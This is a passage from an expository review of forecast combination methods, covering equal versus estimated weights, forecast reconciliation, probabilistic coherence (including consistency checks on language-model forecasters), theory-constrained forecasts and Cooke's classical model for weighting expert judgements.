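Qian and colleagues therefore distinguish between matching the best individual forecast, without knowing in advance which it is, and finding a combination that beats all of them. The minimum extra error from trying to match the best forecast grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasts, while the extra error from trying to find the best weights can grow almost in proportion to that number. They recommend a method that treats the simple average as one more candidate and gives the average more weight if it has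 performed well.

### Surveys of professional forecasters

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs, has collected quarterly forecasts since 1968. Elliott used its forecasts of real GDP from 1980 onwards to form 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had each made predictions for at least 15 of the same quarters. For each group, he estimated weights from the first two thirds of the record and tested them on the rest. The simple average beat the estimated weights in 64 percent of groups. He also included the best-subset average:

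| Method | Groups in which it was the best | Groups in which it was the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weights | 28% | 59% |
| Simple average | 45% | 29% |
| Best-subset average | 27% | 12% |

The survey data also fit the conditions under which equal weights do well. Most pairs of forecasters had similar error variances, and only one of 1,229 pairs had negatively correlated errors.

Elliott and Liao later used the survey's GDP forecasts from 1968 to 2019. They found 6,648 groups of three forecasters with more than 40 shared quarters, and the simple average was better in only about half of them. The break-even calculation predicts this for longer records, although the periods and forecasters also differed. The thousands of groups make both results look stronger than they are, because the same forecasters and recessions appear in many of them.

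In 2013, Véronique Genre and colleagues compared many ways of combining forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. Wang and colleagues report that few of these methods beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment. According to Qian and colleagues, the advantage of the more complicated methods became unclear when the test period included the financial crisis. A change in the forecasters' relative accuracy could explain this.

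### Forecasting competitions and epidemics

Estimated weights have done better when forecasters could learn them from many similar problems. In the M4 competition, whose results appeared in 2020, participants forecast 100,000 series of economic, business and other data. The second most accurate method combined nine standard models, with weights that depended on 42 features of each series, such as its trend and seasonal pattern. It learned how these features should affect the weights from all the series together, which provided far more past errors than the few dozen a single series may offer.

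Simple methods were still competitive. Wang and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall. They also describe a 2021 comparison across many datasets by Julia Gastinger and colleagues. The best method varied with the data source, but simple averages gave larger improvements on average than more complex methods.

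Trained weights have also succeeded in forecasting influenza. In 2019, Nicholas Reich and colleagues reported combining 21 models during the 2017/18 US flu season, with weights based on how well each model had predicted earlier seasons. The combination beat each of the 21 models on average, as well as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's simple average of all the forecasts submitted to its challenge. The two combinations used different sets of models, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

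COVID-19 was less predictable because forecasters had no earlier seasons to learn from. In a 2022 paper, Evan Ray and colleagues compared trained and untrained combinations for the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' forecasts of cases and deaths. They recommend the equally weighted median as a good choice because forecasts occasionally didn't match the reported data and the teams' relative accuracy changed over time. A median is less sensitive than an average to one extreme forecast. They found trained weights could still help when some teams had a stable record of good performance.

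### When averaging counts shared information too heavily

A simple average can also be inefficient when all the forecasters are equally good. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, develops an argument of Granger's in which each forecaster uses both public information, which everyone has, and private information. Averaging cancels some of the errors in the private information but none of those in the public information.

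Suppose there are ten forecasters, and that the public information and each forecaster's private information would each give an estimate with an independent error of variance 1. Each forecaster sensibly weights the two estimates equally and has an MSE of 0.5. The simple average of the ten forecasts has an MSE of 0.275. Someone with all 11 pieces of information would weight them equally and have an MSE of 0.091, a third as much. The simple average does worse because it gives the public information half the weight instead of an eleventh.

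The Bates–Granger formula can't correct this, because it gives equal weights to ten equally accurate forecasters with equally correlated errors. The correction requires a separate forecast based only on public information. The best combination is then 1.82 times the simple average minus 0.82 times the public forecast. Usually nobody can observe the public forecast separately, but Christopher Crowe (2010) estimated a correction from the change in the average forecast since the previous month. Wallis reports that Crowe used economic growth forecasts for 38 countries from 1989 to 2006, and that the correction would have reduced the typical error by about 5 percent in 2007 and 2008.

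A 2026 working paper, *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, also adjusts the combined forecast instead of searching for better weights. As a starting point, it recommends correcting the simple average with a coefficient of about 0.5, and it finds that this often improves accuracy materially. Correction also makes many poorly performing combinations with estimated weights competitive.

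## Forecasts that must add up or obey a theory

The previous section covered rival forecasts of a single quantity. Companies and governments also forecast different quantities that must fit together, such as sales in each region and sales in the whole country. National sales equal the sum of regional sales by definition, so this constraint cannot be false. The rules of probability are equally certain, but a relation from economic theory, such as one between interest rates and household spending, may be false.

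### Regional and national forecasts

Suppose the forecasts of next year's sales, in millions, are 10 ± 1 for region A, 12 ± 2 for region B and 25 ± 2 for the country. The regional forecasts add up to 22, which is 3 less than the national forecast. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, explain that such gaps are normal because regional teams often make the local forecasts while a central office makes the national one. Even a single team may use different data and models for each series. Forecast reconciliation adjusts the forecasts so that they add up.

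If the three errors are independent, the gap has a variance of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. As with the islanders, the best guess comes from dividing the gap in proportion to the variances. Region A's forecast rises by a ninth of 3, to 10.33. Region B's rises by four ninths of 3, to 13.33, and the national forecast falls by the same amount, to 23.67. The national error bar shrinks from 2 to about 1.5 because the new figure combines two forecasts of national sales. It is the inverse-variance average of the direct forecast, 25 ± 2, and the regional sum, 22 ± 2.24.

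The standard method for larger problems is minimum-trace reconciliation, which Wickramasuriya and colleagues published in 2019. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) calls it the current state of the art. The formula is

ỹ = S(SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹ŷ.

Here ŷ lists the original forecasts and ỹ the reconciled ones. S is a table of zeros and ones that records which regions make up each total, and W contains the variances and covariances of the forecast errors. The formula minimizes the trace, which is the sum of the reconciled forecasts' error variances, among linear methods that leave forecasts unchanged if they already add up.

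The next table compares it with two simpler methods. Bottom-up forecasting replaces the national forecast with the sum of the regional ones, and equal sharing divides the gap into three equal parts.

| Method | Region A | Region B | Country | Sum of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 10 ± 1 | 12 ± 2 | 25 ± 2 | 9.0 |
| Bottom-up | 10 ± 1 | 12 ± 2 | 22 ± 2.24 | 10.0 |
| Equal sharing | 11 ± 1.15 | 13 ± 1.53 | 24 ± 1.53 | 6.0 |
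| Minimum trace | 10.33 ± 0.94 | 13.33 ± 1.49 | 23.67 ± 1.49 | 5.3 |

Bottom-up forecasts add up, but here they are less accurate overall than the original forecasts. Equal sharing does nearly as well as the minimum-trace method, but it makes the forecast for region A worse.

Wang and colleagues classify reconciliation as a type of forecast combination. Li and colleagues prove that minimum-trace reconciliation is equivalent to solving one combination problem for each of the smallest units, such as a region, and adding up the results. Each problem combines the unit's direct forecast with the indirect forecasts that the totals imply. Region A's indirect forecast is 25 − 12 = 13, with an error of ± 2.83. The Bates–Granger formula gives it a ninth of the weight, which again produces 10.33. This helps explain adjustments that can look odd. For example, a large retailer's forecast for bottled water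 in one store may change because of sales forecasts for unrelated products or distant regions.

Li and colleagues report that the minimum-trace method and its extensions have consistently beaten bottom-up forecasts and top-down ones, which split a national forecast among the regions. The new versions they tested on electricity generation and labour force data were competitive with existing methods and sometimes more accurate.

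### Why making forecasts add up lowers the total error

In 2021, Panagiotelis and colleagues published a geometric account of reconciliation, in which the three forecasts are the coordinates of a point in space. All the points whose coordinates add up correctly form a plane, and the true sales figures must lie on it. The original forecasts, (10, 12, 25), lie off the plane. Equal sharing moves them to the nearest point on it, (11, 13, 24).

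The line from the original point to this nearest point meets the plane at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance to the truth falls by the squared distance moved, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, wherever on the plane the truth lies. The sum of the squared errors falls from 5 to 2 if sales turn out to be 11, 14 and 25, and from 29 to 26 if they turn out to be 8, 12 and 20.

The anthropologists studying the islanders could not get such a guarantee from any method that uses a possibly biased estimate, because their constraint might be false. Even here the guarantee covers only the total error, so a single forecast can get worse, as in the first case, where the national forecast of 25 was exactly right before reconciliation changed it.

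The minimum-trace method has the same guarantee if each squared error is first divided by the variance of that forecast's error. If the errors are correlated, the distance measure must also include the correlations. The ordinary sum of squared errors falls on average, but it can rise in a particular year. Suppose sales are 13, 12 and 25, so the whole gap came from the forecast for region A. The method closes most of the gap by changing the other two forecasts, because they are usually less precise, and the sum rises from 9 to 10.7.

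### What can go wrong when the constraint is true

The minimum-trace formula assumes that every original forecast is right on average. If the national office is habitually too optimistic, reconciliation reduces its bias but passes some of it on to the regions. In the example, a national forecast that is 3 too high on average becomes 1.67 too high, while region A's forecast becomes 0.33 too high and region B's 1.33 too high. For each region, the added bias exactly cancels the gain in precision, so the break-even bias is 3, again one standard error of the gap. The national forecast still improves, and the combined error of the three forecasts still falls.

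Bias in the most trusted forecast is more harmful. If region A's forecast is too high on average, the method moves it by only a ninth of the gap and adjusts the other two by four ninths each. When that bias exceeds about 4.5, reconciliation raises the sum of the three mean squared errors. A forecaster can subtract the average past error before reconciling, but needs a long enough record to estimate the bias.

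The formula also needs W, which forecasters must estimate from past errors. An organization with 100 series must estimate 5,050 variances and covariances. If it has fewer past forecasts than series, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula cannot be used. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) points out that estimating the matrix is especially hard for complex hierarchies and long forecast horizons.

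Bad estimates of the forecasts' errors can do harm even when the constraint is exactly true. If an analyst took the error in region A's forecast to be ±4 instead of ±1, that forecast would absorb two thirds of the gap. The true variances would then sum to 9.5, which is worse than leaving the forecasts unadjusted.

As with rival forecasts, one remedy is to ignore the correlations and use only the variances, an option that *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* (2020) describes. If the errors in the two regional forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, ignoring it raises the sum of variances from the lowest possible value of 4.9 to 5.0. Another remedy keeps the covariances but moves each one partway to zero. According to *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series* (2021), this was the most effective of the estimators that Wickramasuriya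 and colleagues considered.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. The two should add up to 1, so at least one must be wrong. Subtracting half of the 0.2 excess from each gives 0.5 and 0.5. Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Whatever happens, one of the original forecasts misses by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so their scores add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. After the adjustment, they add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

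Statisticians call a set of probabilities coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a general theorem about them:

- For every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens.
- For a coherent forecast, no other forecast scores at least as well in every case.

The theorem holds for the Brier score and for every other continuous, proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their real beliefs. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a Brier score of 0.24 from saying 0.6 and 0.2425 from saying 0.65. Scoring by the absolute difference is not proper, because saying 0.65 would improve the expected score from 0.48 to 0.47. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination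 Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

The proof resembles the argument about the plane. Each possible outcome is a list of zeros and ones, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists. They form a solid shape with the possible outcomes at its corners. An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape, and the nearest point of the shape is closer to every corner than the forecast is. For other scoring rules, the proof replaces ordinary distance with a measure that fits the rule.

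For example, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 to rain on Saturday afternoon and only 0.55 to rain at any time on Saturday. The second event includes the first, so it can't be less likely. The nearest coherent forecast gives both events 0.75. The next table shows the sum of the two Brier scores for each possible outcome.

| Outcome | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in the afternoon | 0.205 | 0.125 |
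| Rain only at another time of day | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 |

As with sales forecasts, only the total is certain to improve. When the forecaster who gave 0.6 to both an event and its opposite changes both to 0.5, the forecast of whichever one happens gets worse. The theorem also puts no limit on how bad a coherent forecast can be. Giving 0.5 to every event and its opposite is coherent but uninformative.

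### How much people gain from coherence

In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues measured the gain on five sets of forecasts. Each judge gave probabilities for 10 simple events, such as whether a share would rise, and 24 combinations of events, such as whether two shares would both rise. Finding the nearest coherent forecast exactly is impractical for large panels, because 30 simple events can turn out in about a billion ways. They instead corrected small groups of related forecasts, such as those for two events and their combination, one group at a time, and repeated the process. The forecasts settled within ten rounds. For the largest panel, the method took about 10 seconds, compared with several hours for an earlier one.

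The table gives average Brier scores, for which lower is better.

| Subject of the forecasts | Judges | Original forecasts | Each judge made coherent | Simple average of judges | Panel made coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
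| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Making each judge coherent lowered the score by 9 to 19 percent. The original forecasts were weak, and those for share prices and Houston scored worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for everything would get. The theorem guarantees that the score can't rise, so the experiments show only the size of the gain. The researchers therefore also measured the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not, which coherence isn't guaranteed to improve. It too improved in all five sets.

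Making the whole panel coherent lowered the Brier score by a further 3 to 14 percent compared with a simple average of the judges. A simple average can be incoherent even if every judge is coherent, because some judges may skip some questions. For example, if Alice gives an event a probability of 0.2, Chris gives it 0 and Bob skips it, the average is 0.1. If Bob then gives 0.4 to that event happening together with a second one, Chris gives 0 and Alice skips the question, the average for both events happening is 0.2, twice the average for the first event. Predd and colleagues developed this use of the method further in 2008, in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, to let experts choose which events to assess.

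Judges who give incoherent probabilities may also know less. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues based each judge's weight on the judge's incoherence. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, describes the experiments and reanalyses the data. Fifty-eight students gave probabilities for statements on 60 topics, for instance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. A student who answered 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 would be 0.3 over, and the nearest coherent answers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The distance between the two sets of answers, 0.17, measures the student's incoherence. The researchers averaged the corrected answers, giving less weight to students with larger distances.

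*How generalizable is good judgment* cites this and three other studies as evidence that weighting by coherence can make a group's forecasts over 30 percent more accurate than a simple average. This is a larger gain than correcting each judge's answers usually brings. Weighting helps because large inconsistencies between a judge's related answers suggest that the judge is guessing, so the judge's other answers are probably unreliable too. But Collins and colleagues found that coherence was less useful when the way researchers asked the questions made it trivial to achieve, and that giving nearly all the weight to the most coherent judges sometimes reduced accuracy. Coherence on one task also had only limited value for predicting accuracy on another.

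### Consistency in language models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, studied both uses of coherence in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They wanted to judge forecasts of distant events without waiting for the outcomes, so they asked each model about logically related events in separate questions. They then measured how far its answers departed from ten rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.

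Their main measure treats the answers as prices in a betting market and calculates how much a trader could be certain to win. With probabilities of p for an event and q for its opposite, the certain profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero if p + q = 1. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, it is about 0.01, or one cent in a market with a one-dollar subsidy. The researchers counted any larger profit as a violation. By this standard, the forecasts from OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about opposites in more than half of the pairs.

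The more consistent models were usually more accurate. Across models, the correlation between average inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions the researchers generated from news articles. Violations of the rule about conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations with the Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71. This rule requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, to equal the probability of both. Violations of the rule about opposites had less consistent correlations, at 0.60 and −0.36. But the researchers tested only a small group of models, all from 2024, and better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. Even errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score.

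The researchers then used a program to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent. The program asked the model related questions, found the consistent probabilities that would earn the trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. Repeating this process made the model more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

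This result does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a better total over all the related questions, because the program answered only one of them. Shared errors are another likely reason. A model that overestimates a candidate's chance of winning will probably also underestimate the chance of losing, so the two probabilities can still add up to 1. As with the outdated population register in the islanders' example, the constraint can't remove an error that does not show up in the gap. Suppose a model's probabilities have a shared error of ± 0.20 and a separate random error of ± 0.05 for each question. Averaging the direct answer with the one implied by the opposite question halves the variance of the random error but reduces the total mean squared error by only 3 percent.

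### Imposing an economic theory

In *Economic theory and forecasting*, Giacomini (2015) argues that a slightly false economic theory can still improve forecast accuracy, as Wallace argued for constraints in regression, and that a true theory may add nothing useful. Giacomini therefore recommends comparing the accuracy of forecasts with and without the theory, using models fitted to a limited span of past data. A test that assumes unlimited data would ignore the estimation error that a false theory can help to reduce.

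A true theory may barely improve a short-term forecast. Suppose a currency is 10 percent too expensive relative to the prices of goods at home and abroad, and half of this gap closes in four years. On average, the currency then falls by about 0.14 percent in the first month. If the exchange rate typically moves by 3 percent in a month, including this fall in the forecast lowers the mean squared error by about 0.2 percent.

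Giacomini and Ragusa (2014), in *Theory-coherent forecasting*, provide a way to impose a theory on a forecast from a model that does not use it. Many theories describe only averages. One example is the Euler equation, which describes how households divide their spending between the present and the future:

average of β × (Cₜ₊₁/Cₜ)^(−α) × (1 + Rₜ₊₁) = 1.

C is consumption and R is the return on savings after inflation. β measures how patient households are, and α measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them. If the equation did not hold, households could do better by saving a little more or a little less. With β = 0.96 and α = 2, for example, the equation implies a return of 5.2 percent when consumption is certain to grow by 0.5 percent.

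The method starts from a forecast that gives a probability to every possible future, and changes it as little as possible until it satisfies the equation. In practice, the forecaster simulates many futures from the original model and gives each one a weight of

exp(η + λg),

where g is the amount by which that future misses the equation. The computer chooses λ so that the weighted average of g is zero, and η so that the weights average one. Variables that do not appear in the equation can change too. If the equation gives more weight to futures with low returns, and those futures also tend to have low economic growth, the growth forecast falls.

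Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 3 ± 1 percent, while a theory implies an average of 2 percent. The method moves the forecast to 2 ± 1. Giacomini and Ragusa score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the theory is right, the expected score rises by 0.5. If the true average is 2.5, the expected score does not change, and if it is 3, the expected score falls by 0.5. In this example, imposing the theory helps when it is closer to the truth than the model. The general proof that the method improves the expected score assumes that the theory is true.

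### Inflation and consumption

*Incorporating theoretical restrictions into forecasting by projection methods* (Giacomini and Ragusa, 2011), an earlier version of the work, reports detailed results for the United States. The original forecasts came from two vector autoregressions, one with 5 variables and one with 25. Giacomini and Ragusa fitted each model to 20 years of data at a time and tested the forecasts on later quarters up to 2008. The table shows how much imposing the Euler equation changed the mean squared error when β was 0.96 and α was 2. Negative figures are improvements.

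| Forecast | Small model, one quarter ahead | Small model, four quarters ahead | Larger model, one quarter ahead | Larger model, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +3% | 0% | −1% | −7% |
| Consumer prices | −89% | −8% | +1% | −1% |
| Central bank interest rate | +18% | +1% | −1% | −7% |
| One-year bond yield | −3% | 0% | 0% | +1% |
| Consumption | +41% | +2% | −4% | −37% |

Only the improvements of 89 and 37 percent were statistically significant. The 89 percent improvement reflects the small model as much as the theory, because the larger model's price forecasts did not improve. Giacomini and Ragusa suggest that the larger model already contained the relevant information about economic activity. The equation that improved the small model's price forecasts also made that model's forecasts of consumption one quarter ahead much worse, even though the researchers had tested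 the equation beforehand and the data did not reject it at the 5 percent level.

The 2014 article used a model with 22 variables, stock returns instead of bond yields, and different values of β and α. According to Giacomini, imposing the equation improved the model's probability forecasts between 1980 and 2009, as well as its point forecasts of stock returns.

### Bond yields and exchange rates

If imposing a theory improves a forecast, that does not show the theory is right, because almost any constraint leaves a forecaster fewer quantities to estimate. Giacomini describes a 2011 study with Andrea Carriero that tested this on bond yields, using the theory that bond prices leave no opportunity for riskless profit. The researchers combined forecasts that obeyed the theory with forecasts that did not, and measured the theory's usefulness by the best weight on the forecasts that obeyed it.

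When the researchers judged the forecasts by squared error, the theory was no more useful than assuming that yields follow a random walk, in which the best forecast of next month's yield is this month's. That assumption is unrelated to the theory but simplifies the model just as much. The theory was useful when they judged the forecasts by the profits of an investor who relied on them. The best constraint can therefore depend on what the forecast is for.

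Exchange rates are a harder test of theory. Purchasing power parity holds that exchange rates adjust until goods cost the same in different countries. A 2013 survey by Barbara Rossi, cited by Giacomini, found a general consensus that this theory does not help to predict exchange rates. Some other theories, such as those based on how central banks set interest rates, had some success over short horizons, but the relationships were unstable, and a random walk remained hard to beat.

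Adding more theory did not solve the problem. Many central banks use models that derive the behaviour of the whole economy from assumptions about households and firms. In the studies that Giacomini reviewed, simpler statistical models and surveys of forecasters usually predicted inflation and interest rates better. The best-known of these central bank models was slightly better only at forecasting economic growth about two years ahead. Its forecasts became worse after it was published in 2007, perhaps because its designers had made choices that suited the data they already had.

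A forecaster can also treat a theory as a soft constraint. In 2004, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide proposed a method that pulls a statistical model's estimates partway towards the values a theory implies. Giacomini reports some evidence that the method forecast better between 1985 and 2000 than either the theory or the statistical model alone.

The constraint can come from expert forecasts instead of a theory. In 2013, Carlo Altavilla, Giacomini and Ragusa used the same reweighting method to make a model of bond yields agree with the average forecast in a survey of experts, which substantially improved the model's forecasts. Giacomini suggests that the experts were better than the model at using new information, such as central bank announcements.

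## Weighting expert judgements

Inverse-variance weights require an error bar for every estimate. The anthropologists calculated theirs from their sample sizes, and economic forecasters can use their past errors. An expert who estimates how much ash a dormant volcano would throw out has few past errors to use, so the error bar is also a judgement, and experts often make it too small.

Suppose one expert claims a standard error of ± 1 but actually has one of ± 3. A second expert correctly claims ± 2, and the two experts' errors are independent. If we weight the experts by their claimed errors, the first gets 80 percent of the weight.

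| Method | Weight on first expert | Weight on second expert | Error implied by the claims | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights from the claims | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Second expert alone | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Simple average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Inverse-variance weights from the real errors | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Weighting the experts by the errors they claim appears to be the most accurate method but has the largest real error. The simple average is better whenever the first expert's real error exceeds about 1.5, so moderate overconfidence is enough to make this weighting harmful. The estimate suffers when some experts are more overconfident than others. If both experts understated their errors by the same factor, the weights would still be right and only the reported uncertainty would be wrong.

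### Experts who share errors

Like economic forecasters, experts in one field usually have correlated errors. Suppose k experts are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their simple average then has a variance of

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

The average of n independent experts would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

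Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived the number n of independent experts who would be as informative as k equally accurate experts with correlated, normally distributed errors. If every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, n approaches 1/ρ as k grows but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 2 experts are worth | 5 experts are worth | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Upper limit |
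|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred experts is less accurate than the average of two independent ones. If ten such experts each have an error of ± 2, someone who assumed independence would report an error of ± 0.6 for their average, when the real error is ± 1.5. Equal weights are already the best choice here, so changing the weights can't reduce the error.

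### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for checking experts' error bars is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, which Cooke also calls seed questions. These come from the experts' field, and the researchers know the answers or will soon know them. For example, a volcano study might ask about past eruptions elsewhere.

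The method then has these steps:

1. For every question, each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert believes that the true value has a 5 percent chance of lying below the first number, a 50 percent chance of lying below the second and a 95 percent chance of lying below the third.
2. The researchers count how many true answers to the seed questions fall into each of the four intervals that these numbers create. If the expert's uncertainty is right, the expected shares are 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent.
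3. The calibration score measures how well the observed shares, s, match the expected ones, p. With N seed questions, it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ s ln(s/p). In other words, it is roughly the chance that an expert with honest percentiles would do at least this badly.
4. The information score measures how narrow the expert's intervals are. For each question, the researchers take a range that covers all the experts' answers, with some margin, and calculate Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of that range in each interval. They then average over the questions.
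5. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The researchers usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.
6. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

The two experts from the earlier example show how the scores interact. The true value should fall outside the first expert's 90 percent interval about 58 percent of the time. Suppose the true answers to ten seed questions fall into the first expert's four intervals 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, and into the second expert's 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. If each question has a range of 20 and both intervals sit in the middle of it, the scores are:

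| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (claims ± 1, really ± 3) | 0.0018 | 1.32 | 0.002 |
| Second (claims ± 2, really ± 2) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.49 |

The first expert's narrow intervals earn nearly twice the second expert's information score, but the first expert's calibration score is almost 400 times lower, so the second expert gets at least 99.5 percent of the weight. The weighted estimate then has an error of 2.0, which is better than trusting the experts' stated uncertainty but worse than the simple average's 1.8, because the first expert's estimates still contain useful information. The method measures how well experts state their uncertainty, and an expert can be overconfident without being much less accurate than the others.

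Ten seed questions are also too few to detect overconfidence reliably. If errors are normally distributed, an expert who states only half the real error would still score above 0.05 on calibration about 44 percent of the time. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding, and much of the work is writing good seed questions.

The last step differs from the averaging in the islander example. Two independent estimates of 50 ± 2 average to 50 ± 1.4, but averaging their probability distributions gives 50 ± 2, however many experts agree. The pooled distribution is therefore too wide if the experts' errors are independent, but it does not become falsely precise when they share an error. It also preserves disagreement. If one expert's 90 percent interval runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 20 to 30, averaging the endpoints gives 10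 to 20, which both experts consider very unlikely. The average of the two distributions covers both original intervals.

### Testing performance weights against equal weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance-based weights from the classical model with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015. They scored each combined forecast as if it were an expert, by multiplying its calibration and information scores. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies. But the comparison used the same seed questions to choose the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weights.

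A fairer test calculates the weights from some of the seed questions and scores the result on the others. In 2008, Robert Clemen did this for 14 earlier studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights beat simple averaging in only nine, and luck alone would produce at least nine wins about a fifth of the time.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose the true answers to ten seed questions fall into an expert's four intervals 2, 4, 3 and 1 times, which gives a calibration score of 0.31. Leaving out one of the two questions whose answers fell below the expert's 90 percent interval raises the score to 0.73. Leaving out one whose answer fell within that interval lowers it to between 0.20 and 0.27. The expert therefore has about three times as much influence on a question they got badly wrong as on one they got right.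 *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews this and other attempts at cross-validation.

Colson and Cooke instead calculated the weights from 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20 percent, repeating this for every possible split. With ten questions, there are 45 splits. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. Their average calibration score was about three quarters of that for equal weights, but their information score was twice as high, so the product of the two was about 1.5 times as high.

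On new questions, equal weights gave better-calibrated forecasts, but performance weights did better overall because their narrower intervals were more informative. Which weighting is better therefore depends on how much a user values narrow intervals. An engineer setting the height of a flood barrier might prefer the wider intervals from equal weights, because building too low would do more harm than building too high.

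The combined score also gives little information about the accuracy of a single best estimate, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi examined in a 2019 draft of a paper they published in 2021. The published version uses a simple average of the experts' medians as its baseline. The median of the performance-weighted distribution improved on this baseline by 65 percent, and the median of the equally weighted distribution by 46 percent. The draft's figures were 58 and 29 percent. Much of the improvement thus comes from pooling whole distributions rather than from the weights. If three fairly confident experts have medians of 10, 12 and 1,000, the average is 341, while the median of the pooled distribution is close to 12.

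Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe (2015) argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because researchers can't reliably measure expertise on the questions that matter. An expert may know a great deal about past eruptions and still be a poor judge of the next one. If the seed questions used to set the weights measure mostly luck or irrelevant knowledge, the weights only add noise, as estimated weights do when economic forecasts are combined.

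To test whether the differences between experts were due to luck, Cooke's group randomly shuffled answers among the experts within each panel. If luck explained everything, the shuffled panels would show as much variation in performance as the real ones. They rejected the luck hypothesis at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging seed questions. It does not show that ten questions are enough to identify them, or that the ranking carries over to the questions of interest.

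Later studies reached more cautious conclusions. Victoria Hemming and colleagues applied performance weights to ecological judgements and found that the weights could improve the results but were not guaranteed to. Hemming's team considers seed questions most useful for checking the final forecast, whichever weights produced it. In 2023, Gayan Dharmarathne and colleagues used a version of the James–Stein estimator to pull uncertain weights closer together. In theory this should have reduced the error, but cross-validation on the two studies with enough seed questions was inconclusive.

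### Averaging two opinions or choosing one

Most people who consult an expert have no seed questions, and must decide how to use the expert's estimate alongside their own. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people mainly either choose one of the estimates or average them.

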